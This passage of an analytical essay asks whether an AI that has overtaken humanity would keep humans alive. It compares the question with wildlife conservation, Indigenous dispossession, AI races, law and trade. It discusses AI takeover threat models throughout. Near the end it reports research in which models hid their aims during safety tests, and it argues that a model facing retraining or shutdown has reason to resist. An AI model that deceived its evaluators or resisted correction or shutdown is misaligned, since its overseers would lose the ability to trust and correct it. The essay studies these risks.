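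Wildlife has often met the intermediate outcomes that Levin considers unlikely. Wild mammals have lost about 70% of their total mass since the 1850s, but most of the species survive. People had no need to eliminate animals such as deer, which can't organise against them, so this doesn't refute Levin. People were more thorough with animals that seemed a threat, and they eliminated wolves from Britain.

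Levin's argument is strongest for an AI only somewhat more powerful than humanity, which might not consider itself safe until it had killed its opponents. The argument is weaker for an AI so much more powerful that it could disarm people without hurting them. Such an AI might let humans live after defeating them because they would be helpless. The commenter who proposed several guards for each person had this kind of AI in mind.

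### Races between AIs

The month's delay that would barely affect a single ruling AI could ruin one with rivals. Suppose two equally large AIs control industries that double in size every year. If only one pauses for a month to keep Earth livable, it ends up about 6% smaller than its rival. If their industries double every month, it ends up half its rival's size. Christiano explained in his comment that growing a couple of days faster barely benefits society as a whole, but can give one competitor a much larger share of the total.

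Competition can erode a reserve even if the AI that keeps it stays just as kind. Suppose again that two AIs start out equal, one kind to humans and one indifferent, and that sparing resources for humans makes the kind one grow 5 percentage points a year more slowly. After fifty years it will be about a twelfth of the other's size, and most of the economy will belong to the indifferent AI.

An AI that reserves land for humans can keep them safe while staying poorer than its rivals, provided the AIs respect one another's borders. If stronger AIs can take from weaker ones, it must grow as fast as its rivals or lose the reserve along with everything else. The disadvantage of keeping a reserve should shrink over time, because the land and energy humans need would be a large sacrifice for an industry confined to Earth but a trivial one for an industry spread over many stars. The reserve is therefore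 most at risk early on, when the AIs are growing fast and still competing for Earth.

An agreement could remove the disadvantage. If every AI paused for the same month, none would gain on the others, and each would again lose less than a billionth. All the serious competitors would have to join and be able to detect cheating, and they would need some way to stop outsiders. Governments have found this hard at sea, where they protect far less of the waters they share than of their own. Their high seas treaty came into force more than two years after they adopted it. In that time, an industry that doubled every year would have grown more than fourfold.

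AIs might also agree with one another at humanity's expense. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that they could split the universe and the proceeds of dismantling the biosphere among themselves, leaving humans out of the negotiations. Another pointed to colonialism, in which the European powers constantly fought each other and still conquered everyone else. But a third saw no reason why AIs should find it easier to cooperate with one another than with people. An agreement among AIs would therefore protect humans only if at least one party to it insisted on including them.

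An early monopoly would end the race more reliably, since a single AI would have no rivals to keep up with, but humans would then depend on that AI's preferences. They could be safer than among a dozen competitors if it cared about them even slightly, but if it didn't, no other AI could step in and the outcome would be what Soares describes.

### Losing ground without a takeover

Competition could shrink humanity's share even if no AI seized power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to run them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose that reason to look after human interests. Harari had a similar fear for people whose work was no longer needed.

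No AI has to plan this, and each step can look sensible to the humans who take it. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that slows its AI economy falls behind its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these losses reinforce one another, because wealth created by AI can buy political influence, which can lead to policies that replace people faster. Humans might keep their votes and legal ownership of their property but have less and less say in what happens.

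Here the growth model applies to the humans' own budget. Suppose a farmer owns land that a data-centre company wants. If she also owns shares in the AI economy, her wealth may grow as fast as the company's offers, and she can keep refusing to sell. If she lived on wages that have disappeared, she may have to sell, or be unable to afford food grown on land that other people have already sold, and so could lose her share through lawful sales alone.

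The argument is weaker where people keep real political power. Voters who saw food prices rising faster than their incomes could tax AI companies and share out the money, or ban the conversion of farmland. They would probably act before they starved. But other countries might not follow, and then the country that protected its farmland would be in the same position as the AI that paused for a month.

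### Moving industry into space

All this assumes that AI industry will keep competing for the land where people live, which it might not. Almost all of the Sun's light misses Earth, so an economy that could build in space would find most of its energy there. Land on Earth might then stay cheap relative to the AI's wealth, and V would no longer rise with W.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including Greenblatt, describes a future of this kind. The United States and China together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. By 2036 people have divided the world into three kinds of territory. Robots work in gigantic mines and city-sized factories with no people in them. Many humans live in "arcologies", tall complexes of homes and shops surrounded by nature. The remaining 99% of the world is historic and nature preserves, including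 Paris and Yosemite, which look much as they did in 2025 but have more tourists. The robot economy is moving most of its activity into space.

In the scenario, world output grows by "roughly 200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s, according to a footnote that a reader quoted under AI Futures Project's announcement. This is evidently a slip for 200-fold, since the footnote says the average person's wealth grows by about the same factor. If the value of land for industry also rose 200-fold and the protectors' willingness to pay stayed the same, a starting margin of a thousand to one would shrink to five to one by the end of the decade and, at that rate, disappear about three years later. So the move into space would have to come soon, or people would have to spend some of their new wealth on protecting land.

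Industry might need less land than people expect. A commenter on *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* (July 2026), a critical essay about the scenario, guessed that early advanced AI would use at most 1% of Earth's surface, and probably between 0.0001% and 0.1%. If so, AI factories would use less land than human farming does now.

But factories can harm people who live far away from them. Humanity uses about 19 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If that doubled every year, it would reach 1% of the sunlight arriving at Earth in six to seven years, and would warm the planet about as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. After about thirteen years, it would equal all the sunlight arriving at Earth. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because they mostly use energy that was arriving anyway. Growth that ran on nuclear power, or on energy beamed down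 from space, would be limited by heat rather than land, so the surface could become too hot to live on even if people kept 99% of it.

The scenario avoids this partly because governments agree to cap growth at one doubling a year, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarised an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast. They also report that its authors give the plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance. AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a wish list. The scenario is therefore poor evidence that land would stay cheap if AIs raced one another without such an agreement.

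People in the scenario still make the decisions, and most of what they preserve is their own cities and countryside, so these are not reserves that an AI keeps for humans. The scenario describes how an enormous economy and a livable Earth could physically coexist, but somebody would still have to want that arrangement and be able to enforce it.

### Who would look after the preserves

*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* criticizes the scenario for never explaining who would establish and maintain all this. Governments are already struggling to protect 30% of the world's land by 2030, yet in the scenario they protect 99% six years later, with almost no explanation of how.

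One explanation is that people drift away to the arcologies because there is no work elsewhere. But according to the essay, abandoned places need upkeep to stay preserved. Roofs fall in, paths disappear, and even wild animal populations often need monitoring and management. Abandonment might create a lot of new wilderness, but it wouldn't preserve Paris as it looked in 2025.

The other explanation is a deliberate plan, which would require someone to decide which neighbourhoods become factories and what happens to people who want to stay. The essay's author knows of no existing organisation that could do this. If the market decided, the richest communities would probably get their own districts preserved, regardless of what everyone else thought worth keeping.

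Commenters on the essay were less worried. One thought "more AI" would solve the maintenance problem. If it couldn't, the commenter argued, the economy wouldn't yet have changed enough to make the problem urgent. The author doubted this because much of the knowledge needed to maintain old buildings and landscapes isn't written down, and local people may not want to share it with outsiders. Another commenter suggested that most inhabited places are already like preserves, since zoning rules stop anyone from changing them quickly.

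The zoning suggestion largely explains how the 99% could be preserved. Nobody would have to found thousands of new parks if ordinary planning law kept most places roughly as they are while new industry went elsewhere. But the preserves would then be only as strong as planning law, and the scenario's builders put their arcologies where zoning can't block them. The essay also mentions a family member in the scenario who receives a huge payment for land in an industrial zone, and raises the question of what happens to owners who refuse to sell. If officials can overrule those owners whenever a factory is important enough, they could do the same anywhere in the other 99%.

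## How the protected are treated

Even if an AI kept a lasting reserve for humans, the people inside might hate how the AI treated them. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott observed in *The land ethic* that conservationists as such are not concerned about the injury, pain or death of individual animals, except when so few remain that the species needs every one. They want populations, species and ecosystems to last, and the surest way to do that is often to kill, move, sterilise or cage some of the animals.

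### Managing wild animals

Conservationists often kill animals of one species to save another. *Consequences Matter* (Johnson, Adams and colleagues, 2019), a defence of such killing, reports that mice people brought to Gough Island in the South Atlantic eat nearly two million seabird chicks a year. The mice have driven some species close to extinction, and many of the chicks seem to suffer severely. Culling can also spare animals of the same species a worse death. Thousands of feral horses starved in Australia after managers failed to cull them.

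Moving animals spares their lives but may do nothing else for them. To restore the Canada lynx to Colorado, a recovery programme trapped 218 of them in Alaska and Canada, held them in captivity and released them in the San Juan Mountains, according to *Re-Thinking Felid–Human Entanglements through the Lenses of Compassionate Conservation and Multispecies Studies*. These lynx came from places where the species already lived, so they were moved to benefit Colorado's lynx population, not themselves. Moving animals is also expensive, and Johnson and colleagues note that managers sometimes shoot elephants for this reason.

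Fences and contraceptives are gentler, but one intervention tends to lead to another. South African reserves fence in elephants and lions to keep them off farms. Fenced packs of wild dogs can't find unrelated mates, so managers truck dogs between reserves. A fenced elephant herd can outgrow its land, so some managers dart the cows with a contraceptive vaccine. Wildlife managers have always made such decisions for the animals. An AI that gave humans a fixed territory would face the same problem of people outgrowing their land, since a population growing by 1% a year doubles in about 70 years.

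### The California condor

The California condor survives because people captured every wild one. In the winter of 1984–85 six adults, 40% of the remaining wild flock, died, leaving a single breeding pair, as Alagona recounts in *Biography of a ‘‘Feathered Pig’’* (2004). Activists had spent decades protecting the bird's wilderness, but by then biologists had found that the main problem was lead poisoning, which more wilderness could not prevent. Condors swallowed fragments of lead bullets when they ate carcasses that hunters had left behind.

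Many people who loved condors opposed the capture. The conservationist David Brower compared condors in zoos to "feathered pigs". Noel Snyder, who led the recovery team, complained that some environmentalists would rather let the species have "death with dignity" than see it bred in cages. Activists from the Chumash, a Native Californian people, wrote that their religion would suffer irreparable damage if no condors lived in the wild. The National Audubon Society sued, partly because it feared that nobody would protect the habitat once the condors were gone.

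On Easter Sunday 1987, biologists fired a net from a cannon over the last wild condor, a male they called AC-9. They had caught his mate the previous June, on the day the pair's chick hatched in San Diego from an egg the biologists had taken from the nest. By the time they caught AC-9, she was in the Los Angeles Zoo and showing signs of mating with another male, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California’s Last Condor in Wild Captured*. His capture put all 27 of the world's condors in zoos. Biologists used DNA fingerprinting to choose mates and raised chicks with hand puppets that looked like adult condors.

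The number of condors nearly doubled by 1992, when releases began, and at the end of 2025 there were 607, 392 of them in the wild, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *California Condor Recovery Program 2025 Annual Population Status* (2026). But the wild birds still don't replace themselves. In 2025 they raised 16 chicks while 22 birds died, and deaths also outnumbered chicks in each of the two previous years. The wild population grew that year because zoos released 46 birds.

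Lead poisoning is still the leading known cause of death among condors, accounting for 161 of the 324 deaths since 1992 whose cause is known. Five of the nine birds confirmed to have died of it in 2025 were in California, which has banned lead ammunition for hunting. People have trapped, bred, hand-reared and radio-tagged condors for forty years, partly because managing the birds has been easier than managing the hunters. An AI protecting humans from the side effects of its own industry might also find it easier to move the people than to change the industry.

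Condors lost their freedom, mates and eggs to the rescue program, but most of those alive today would not have hatched without it. Whether the program was good for AC-9 is a separate question from whether it was good for condors as a species. The Audubon Society feared that taking the birds into captivity would weaken the case for protecting their habitat. A similar concern applies to people, because an AI that had moved everyone into shelters, or kept them as digital copies, would have one less reason to keep Earth's surface livable. The fear proved too pessimistic for condors, as the government bought the 11,000-acre ranch where AC-9 was caught and made it a refuge.

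### Shooting owls for owls

The northern spotted owl, whose protection stopped timber sales in Oregon in the 1990s, now faces a second threat, the barred owl. This larger, more aggressive relative from eastern North America spread west during the twentieth century and took over spotted owl territories. Settlers probably helped it cross the Great Plains by planting trees and suppressing fires.

David Wiens and colleagues (2021) tested a remedy in *Invader removal triggers competitive release in a threatened avian predator* by removing 2,485 barred owls, nearly all by shooting, from parts of five study areas in Washington, Oregon and California. The number of spotted owls fell by 0.2% a year where they removed barred owls, compared with 12.1% a year where they did not. The higher rate would eliminate 72% of the spotted owls in a decade.

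In August 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a plan that allows trained shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over thirty years. Animal-welfare groups sued to stop it. In October 2025 the Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution to cancel the plan, so it stayed in force. The Service still needed money and willing partners to carry it out on close to that scale.

Barred owls and spotted owls are so closely related that they sometimes interbreed, and there is no reason to think a barred owl minds being shot less than a spotted owl would. Shooting barred owls to protect spotted owls makes sense only if the survival of a species matters in addition to the lives of individual owls. An AI that valued human cultures in the same way might cull English and Mandarin speakers to make room for Welsh speakers.

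### How few would be enough

To conservationists, a species' *minimum viable population* is the smallest population likely to last. Its size depends on the chance of survival they require and the time span they consider. In *Determining Minimum Viable Population Sizes for the Grizzly Bear*, Mark Shaffer simulated births and deaths among Yellowstone's grizzlies and found that 35 to 70 bears would have a 95% chance of lasting at least a century. In a 1981 paper he set a stricter standard, a 99% chance of lasting a thousand years.

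Small populations die out for several reasons. A few bad winters can kill everyone, or all the young in one year may happen to be male. Inbreeding also gradually removes genetic variety. In a simple model with N breeding individuals who mate at random, the fraction of the original variety left after t generations is:

(1 − 1 ÷ 2N)ᵗ

A population with 50 breeders loses a third of its genetic variety over 40 generations, or about a thousand years for humans. With 5,000 breeders, it loses 0.4% over the same period.

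*Minimum viable populations* examined the conclusion of several studies that species in general need at least 5,000 adults to persist for long, and rejected it as a universal rule. Steve Beissinger, a Berkeley professor, explained in *There's no magic number for saving endangered species* (2011) that no single population size guarantees safety for every species, because so much depends on what is causing the decline. For example, 5,000 rhinos have little safety if poachers take 1,000 a year.

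Even the 5,000 figure, which is at the cautious end, is only one in 1.6 million of the world's approximately eight billion people. An AI could kill more than 99.9999% of humanity and still keep enough people to satisfy this rule. It could house them in one small town, and since it could prevent epidemics and choose couples by their DNA, it might decide that a few hundred would be enough.

No conservationist would recommend cutting a healthy species down to the minimum population it needs to survive, or call that a good outcome for humanity. The minimum is a floor for species already in trouble. But once a species has fallen that far, people measure its recovery from that low point. At the end of the last ice age, condors ranged from British Columbia to Mexico and from Florida to New York, and people now celebrate a few hundred in the West. An AI that began to care about humans only after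 most of them were dead could likewise see a population of a few thousand as a success if it was growing.

### The good of the whole

Aldo Leopold, an American forester and ecologist, gave conservationists their best-known moral theory in *A Sand County Almanac*. He wanted people to see themselves as members of a community that includes soil, water, plants and animals. An action is right, he wrote, when it tends to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community". Leopold (1949) conceded that people would go on using the land and its creatures. He asked only that these have a right to keep existing and, "at least in spots", to exist in a natural state. Musk hopes AI would grant humans something close to this.

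Leopold also had a practical reason for restraint. He argued that a conqueror assumes he knows which members of a community are valuable and which are worthless, and always turns out to be wrong. This is a good warning to humans, who have often regretted introducing or removing a species. It would give less reason for restraint to an AI that understood ecosystems far better than people do.

Callicott turned Leopold's sketch into a philosophical theory. In an early version, from 1980, he suggested that an individual deer becomes less precious as deer become more numerous, and that there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears. The philosopher William Aiken concluded that the land ethic would oblige people to "eliminate 90 per cent of our numbers". Tom Regan, who argued for animal rights, called the land ethic "environmental fascism".

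Regan's objection covered deer as well as people. He held that an animal's rights don't depend on how many others of its kind exist, so trapping a common animal wrongs it just as much as trapping a rare one. He also feared that campaigns for endangered species teach people that harming animals matters only when the animals are scarce. Humans would be much safer with an AI that held Regan's view than with one that valued people for their rarity. There are eight billion of us, so the second AI would start by valuing each of us very little.

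Callicott has since rejected many of his early essay's conclusions. He later replied that the land ethic adds to older duties and doesn't replace them, much as a citizen who pays taxes still has to look after her parents. He proposed two rules for when duties conflict. Duties to older and closer communities come first, but a stronger interest on the other side can reverse that order. Loggers are fellow humans, so the first rule favours them over spotted owls. But the owls face extinction, while the loggers face only the loss of jobs, for which they can be compensated, so the second rule favours the owls. If the choice were between killing trees and killing loggers, the rules would favour saving the loggers.

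This answers Aiken and Regan as far as humans are concerned, but it protects people because the decision-maker is human. For an AI, the older and closer community might be other AIs, with humanity in the position of the owls. The first rule would then count against people, who would have to rely on the second. If the AI accepted that rule, people's interest in staying alive would outrank its interest in a few more data centres, but might not outrank the survival of other AIs.

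### Compassionate conservation

A more recent movement wants conservationists to treat individual animals with compassion, and its stricter members reject killing altogether. Johnson and colleagues report that the senior author on a leading 2018 paper from the movement confirmed that she finds all killing for conservation unacceptable. Earlier supporters had allowed harm if the goal was valuable enough.

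Critics reply that refusing to kill can do more harm than killing. According to *Compassionate Conservation Clashes With Conservation Biology*, shooting one fox spares all the animals it would have eaten. Johnson and colleagues cite a study of farms that used guard dogs instead of killing predators. The dogs and farmers together killed more of some predator species than before.

Johnson and colleagues also argue that a conservationist who kills animals but tries to minimise their suffering isn't treating them *merely* as a means. They borrow the point from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who contrasted a scientist who ignores the pain of laboratory animals with one who tries to reduce it. The second scientist treats the animals better but still kills them. By this standard, an AI could cull people painlessly and claim to respect them. *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation*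 questions the same step, since the critics' argument assumes that an action is compassionate whenever it minimises suffering.

The dispute may matter little in practice. Bobier and Allen (2022), in *Compassionate Conservation is indistinguishable from traditional forms of conservation in practice*, contend that the two camps would end up doing much the same things. But the difference could be large for humans under an AI. An AI that added up welfare would kill some people whenever it calculated that others would gain more. One that refused to do harm would never cull anybody, but it might also fail to intervene in a famine. People would presumably want an AI to behave as they expect a doctor to, helping them but refusing to kill them for the general good, and very little in wildlife management follows that pattern.

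### Preserving an improved version

Yudkowsky and Soares warn in If Anyone Builds It that an AI with an urge to preserve humanity might still change people to suit its other preferences. They suggest that people with good enough technology might re-engineer flesh-eating parasites such as the screwworm fly to numb their victims or lay their eggs in plants. An AI might likewise want to change some human states of mind, and produce "a new breed of humans that have music or loneliness edited out".

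The argument holds even if an AI has only mild preferences about people and finds nothing about them abhorrent. People bred pugs from wolves by acting on mild preferences about size, temper and faces for many generations, not because they disliked wolves. An AI might slightly prefer people who are calmer, or who need less space.

A small model makes the condition clearer. Let x be how far the AI changes some human trait, *a* how much it gains from each unit of change, and *k* how strongly it wants people to stay as they are. If its reluctance grows with the square of the change, it chooses the x that maximises

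ax − ½kx²

which is x = a ÷ k. The result is zero only if *a* is zero, so any preference at all leads to some alteration, though a strong wish to preserve people keeps it small. But if the AI's reluctance is proportional to the change, it maximises ax − kx instead, and leaves the trait alone whenever *k* is larger than *a*. The first AI is like the owner of a historic house who would never demolish it but sees no harm in moving a door. The second objects to the first moved door as much as to the tenth.

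So the argument requires only that an AI has some preference about what people are like and no firm objection to small changes, whether or not it dislikes anything about them. An AI with many strange preferences would almost certainly meet the first condition. The second is less certain, and it fails for an AI that cares what people want, since most would refuse to have music removed. Soares's doubts about whether an AI would care in that way, or would steer weak creatures towards its own ideals, therefore matter more here than the analogy with parasites.

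People have treated real parasites more harshly than in the example. In the twentieth century the United States eradicated the screwworm fly within its borders rather than making it less harmful. It released enormous numbers of sterilised flies, so that wild females laid eggs that never hatched. Hardly anyone objected, because the fly harms cattle, deer and sometimes people. Humans eat billions of animals a year, and an AI that sympathised with chickens could regard us much as we regard the screwworm. It would have harsher options than removing people's taste for meat.

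### The zookeeper

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures with AI in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In the "zookeeper" scenario, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate (Conn, *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, 2017). The study guide publisher SuperSummary describes the zoo as comfortable, but says it confines people for ever and provides only the bare necessities.

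The condors' keepers always intended to release them, and critics came to support the keepers once everyone agreed on that goal. The AI in Tegmark's zookeeper scenario has no plan to release its humans. It also keeps only "some" humans, as one would expect if it wanted a viable population and saw no use for more.

In another of Tegmark's scenarios, the "protector god", an equally powerful AI wants people to be happy. It intervenes only in ways that let them feel in control of their lives, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. People have equally little power in both scenarios, but the protector god cares how they experience their lives. A keeper could ignore that and still meet every target for health, population size and genetic diversity.

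### People who lived in the park

Governments have also managed people as part of a reserve. In 1961 the British colonial administration of what is now Botswana created the Central Kalahari Game Reserve, partly so that the San people could keep hunting and gathering there. In 1997 and 2002 Botswana's government moved most of them to settlements outside the reserve. It argued that their way of life had changed and was no longer compatible with protecting wildlife, that services inside the reserve were too expensive, and that people would be better off near schools and clinics. It also cut off the water supply to those who remained.

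Botswana's High Court ruled in 2006 that the government had removed the San from their land unlawfully, but it did not make the government restore services. An appeal court did not confirm until 2011 that residents could use a well at their own expense. Officials may well have believed that they were helping, but they had decided what kind of life would be good for the San and made it very hard for them to live any other way.

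Nobody knows how many people governments have evicted for conservation. Brockington and Igoe (2006) gathered nearly 250 reports for *Eviction for Conservation* and judged the evidence to be poor. Most of the parks in those reports dated from before 1980, but researchers wrote little about the evictions until after 1990, when some of the best-known parks were already decades old.

The evictions rested on the belief that nature does better without people, which looks doubtful where researchers have tested it. Schuster and colleagues (2019) compared thousands of areas in Australia, Brazil and Canada, and found that lands managed by Indigenous peoples had at least as many vertebrate species as protected areas. They relied on maps of where species ought to live, so they may have missed local losses from hunting. Sze and colleagues (2022) found about a fifth less forest loss on Indigenous lands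 across the tropics than on similar land without protection. Many Indigenous lands are remote, but they allowed for this in the comparison. Their result fits Geldmann and colleagues' suspicion that a new park can do harm by weakening local people's rights.

Indigenous people also manage some of the condors. The Yurok Tribe of northern California established a flock in 2022, and it had 25 wild birds by the end of 2025. In 2026 a pair built the region's first condor nest in more than a century, but it failed, according to BenitoLink, a local news site. The tribe handles the birds as closely as any zoo does, so the condors are no freer under its care. But people who might once have lost their land to a refuge now decide how to run one.

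For humans under AI, the equivalent would be a reserve that its residents govern, while the AI guards the border and otherwise stays out. Evidence from Indigenous lands suggests that a protector who wants the place to flourish gives up little by allowing this. That evidence is less reassuring if the AI aims to keep people a particular way, because residents who govern themselves will change. Botswana's government complained about such changes when the San began to keep goats and plant crops.

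## What humans have that wildlife lacks

The San took their government to court, argued that the land was theirs and won, which no wild animal could do. Humans facing advanced AI would have similar advantages. They can speak and sign agreements, they currently own nearly everything, and they are building the AI themselves. Any of these advantages might make the wildlife precedent too pessimistic a guide, but only if it lasted after AI became much more powerful than people.

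### Speech and trade

People who doubt that AI would bargain with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) listed jobs that ants could do for us, such as scraping out pipes, looking for leaks inside walls and chasing pests off crops. People have used ants to control crop pests since about 400 AD. A million ants eat roughly 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging and guesses that they could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

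Humans can't get useful work from ants by force, since killing them yields only dirt and a few crumbs. Grace argues that the real obstacle is communication. We can't tell ants what we want or that we would pay for it, and an ant may not remember a promise for five minutes. Even a simple offer, such as a plate of honey in the garden if the ants leave the house now, would help both sides. AI systems can already talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't exist between humans and AI.

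People cooperate with at least one wild animal that can signal to them. In parts of Africa, a bird called the greater honeyguide leads people to bees' nests, where the people take the honey and the bird eats the wax. But the custom has faded in places where people can easily get sugar. Communication made the trade possible, but the trade also depended on people wanting what the bird had to offer.

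Grace accepts that AI will eventually do everything humans can do, and that humans will then be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. She adds that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way. But nobody would give a creature more to leave than they would spend on removing it by force. An AI that could easily clear a city would offer its residents very little to leave, and they would lose their land.

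Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that human labour might stay worth buying for much longer than people expect. They give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She could earn $500 from legal work in that time, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do the return. An AI that cared only about finding prime numbers might likewise pay people to look after its servers, because steering repair robots would use computing power it needs to find primes. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it can persist even if the AI is better than humans at every task.

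Salib and Goldstein point out that the argument fails if the AI is short of something humans also need. If it is short of energy, feeding people uses up what it most needs, and it would do better to let them "starve in the dark". They think a more powerful AI is less likely to stay short of energy, since it might invent a working fusion reactor. But an AI short of chips can also build more, which takes energy, land and minerals. A chip shortage, which leaves humans useful, therefore seems more likely to be temporary than an energy shortage, which makes them competitors.

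Comparative advantage also guarantees only that some price would suit both sides. That price might not be enough to live on. The lawyer would never pay more than $500 for her tax return, even if the accountant needed $600 to feed his family.

### Property and law

Humans would also have property to sell or live on. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that it matters much more whether future machines obey a law we share than whether they share our values. He compared this to choosing a foreign country to retire to. You would look for people you liked, low prices and little danger of robbery, and you wouldn't care much how the locals answered surveys about their values.

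Hanson thought humans would be in the same position once machines were vastly more capable. Humans would have few skills to offer, but the machines might use the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans. Humans could then live comfortably off their investments in an enormously rich economy.

Hanson also argued that wild animals do badly because they can't keep the law or form productive relations with people, so people pay lip service to them but don't like them much. If he is right, wildlife losses are weak evidence of what would happen to law-abiding humans. One reader objected that each generation of Americans has supported more protection for wild animals. That is broadly true, but the animals still depend on human goodwill, whereas Hanson wants humans to have claims that hold without AI goodwill.

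Another essay, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, objects that an AI that wanted people to do well would be far better for them than one that merely traded fairly, and would also help people who owned nothing. Replying to a similar ideal in *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson said that extremely strict controls would be needed even to try to prove that no later generation of AI would ever acquire unwelcome values. He thought it easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties, and to enforce those contracts. A commenter answered that property is only a social convention, so it would depend on the machines continuing to accept it.

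AIs might have good reason to stop respecting human property. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the observation that theft benefits the thief when the property is worth more than the effort of taking it plus whatever the owner would have produced with it. Humans who owned land and contributed nothing would meet that condition as soon as taking the land became easy.

But the essay argues that this reasoning wrongly imagines one AI dealing with one human. In a large population, law works because most of the powerful agents have committed to siding with the victim of any robbery. A would-be robber has to recruit a majority without anyone reporting the plan. The recruits also have reason to hesitate, because once a majority has looted one group, everyone expects it to happen again, and the looters may be among the next victims.

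Neither consideration requires AIs to feel any sympathy for humans, which is the argument's main appeal. But the argument does require many powerful agents, with none stronger than all the rest combined, so it would not apply to a single AI that had taken over, since that AI would already have a majority by itself.

The argument also weakens if an obvious line separates the victims from everyone else. AIs could rob humans and still trust one another, because no other division would be as clear as the one between humans and machines. To blur that line, the essay recommends a wide variety of AIs and mixtures of human and machine. It also warns against putting humans and machines under separate laws.

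### Treaties with Indigenous nations

The history of the United States is a closer test of these ideas than wildlife is. The Indigenous nations could speak, bargain and fight. They held the land at the start, and the federal government signed hundreds of treaties with them.

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of that land tribes lost. According to historical records, tribes were present on about 7 million square kilometres of what is now the contiguous United States. Today they have a recognised presence on about 427,000, a fall of 93.9%. The fall is 98.9% if each area is counted once for every tribe that used it. About 42% of the tribes have no recognised land at all. The rest hold an average of 2.6% of their former area, and half of them hold 0.4% or less.

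Farrell and colleagues mapped the past by whole counties and the present by much smaller units, which may exaggerate the loss. Gaps in the old records probably leave out some of the loss. Neither problem is large enough to change the overall finding.

The tribes' present land also gets 23% less rain on average than their old land and is 19% less likely to lie above oil and gas basins. Its suitability for farming is mixed. Governments often chose places that settlers considered undesirable, much as they later chose sites for parks.

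American law protected settlers' property fairly well throughout this period, so a general breakdown of law doesn't explain why the tribes lost their land. The line between settlers and Indigenous people was clear enough that a settler could support taking tribal land without fearing for his own farm. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns about this pattern, which is strong evidence against relying on laws that the powerful uphold only among themselves.

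Winning in court did not always help either. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 federal soldiers forced the Cherokee to move west. In 1903 the Court held that Congress could break a treaty whenever it chose.

But courts have enforced some treaties long after the government could have ignored them. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington state to as much as half of the harvestable salmon in their traditional fishing grounds. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had never abolished the reservation it promised the Creek Nation in the nineteenth century. The reservation covers about 3 million acres, including most of Tulsa. Oklahoma's courts then applied the same reasoning to several other nations.

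The tribes could enforce these claims because they had specific written promises that Congress had never clearly withdrawn. They had also survived as organised governments, with members who remembered the promises and lawyers who could argue for them. By then, officials also generally obeyed the federal courts.

It also helped that *McGirt* imposed fairly little on other people. It changed who could prosecute certain crimes on the reservation, but existing owners kept their houses and farms. Two years later the Court gave the state back some of its power to prosecute, and Congress could still abolish the reservation by passing a law.

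The treaties complicate the advice to avoid separate laws for humans and AIs. The tribes' separate status made them easier to rob, but it also gave them promises that ordinary citizens didn't have. A written guarantee for humans might be worth having too, though it would need courts that powerful AIs obeyed. Those courts would also have to rule faster than they did for the Creek, who waited more than a century, because people who had lost their farmland or breathable air could not wait that long.

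### Authorship

AI developers choose what a model learns from, reward behaviour they like, test the result and discard models that fail, whereas no animal had any say in what humans came to want.

People can try to train AIs to care about humans. This is the best reason to think the wildlife precedent is too pessimistic, because it affects the AI's motives directly. Humans set aside some land for animals even though nobody designed them to care about animals, so an AI deliberately trained to care about humans might treat them much better. Salib and Goldstein also mention a smaller and more speculative benefit, which is that AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer that humans do certain jobs, so human work could keep some value even after machines did it more efficiently.

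But humans' ability to shape AI helps them only as far as training works. Salib and Goldstein write that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people want, and they cite research in which models concealed their aims during safety tests. If models can do that, developers who discard every model that fails a test will still keep some that passed by hiding their aims.

A takeover by misaligned AI would mean that training had at least partly failed, and the effect on humans would depend on how it had failed. An AI that cared about people in a slightly mistaken way might still keep them alive, while one that had only learned to seem caring would have no such reason to. Humans would therefore benefit most from having shaped AI's values if AI ran the economy and still honoured their claims. They could rely on that influence least after a takeover, even though they would need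 it most then.

The fact that humans make AIs can also give an AI a reason to fear them. Salib and Goldstein point out that a model whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement that overlaps by 80%. The owner will want to retrain the first model or switch it off. Either would stop the model from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. Wild animals don't pose this kind of threat to humans, because they can't rewrite human preferences.

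Humans would also lose direct control over AI's motives if AI systems began to design their successors. A kind AI would presumably try to make its successors kind, and might do this better than people. But an AI with subtle faults might take the same care to pass them on.

### Deals made early

People could try to make agreements with AI before it grows strong enough to ignore them. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them or their property. The law already gives such rights to companies, whose goals also differ from people's.

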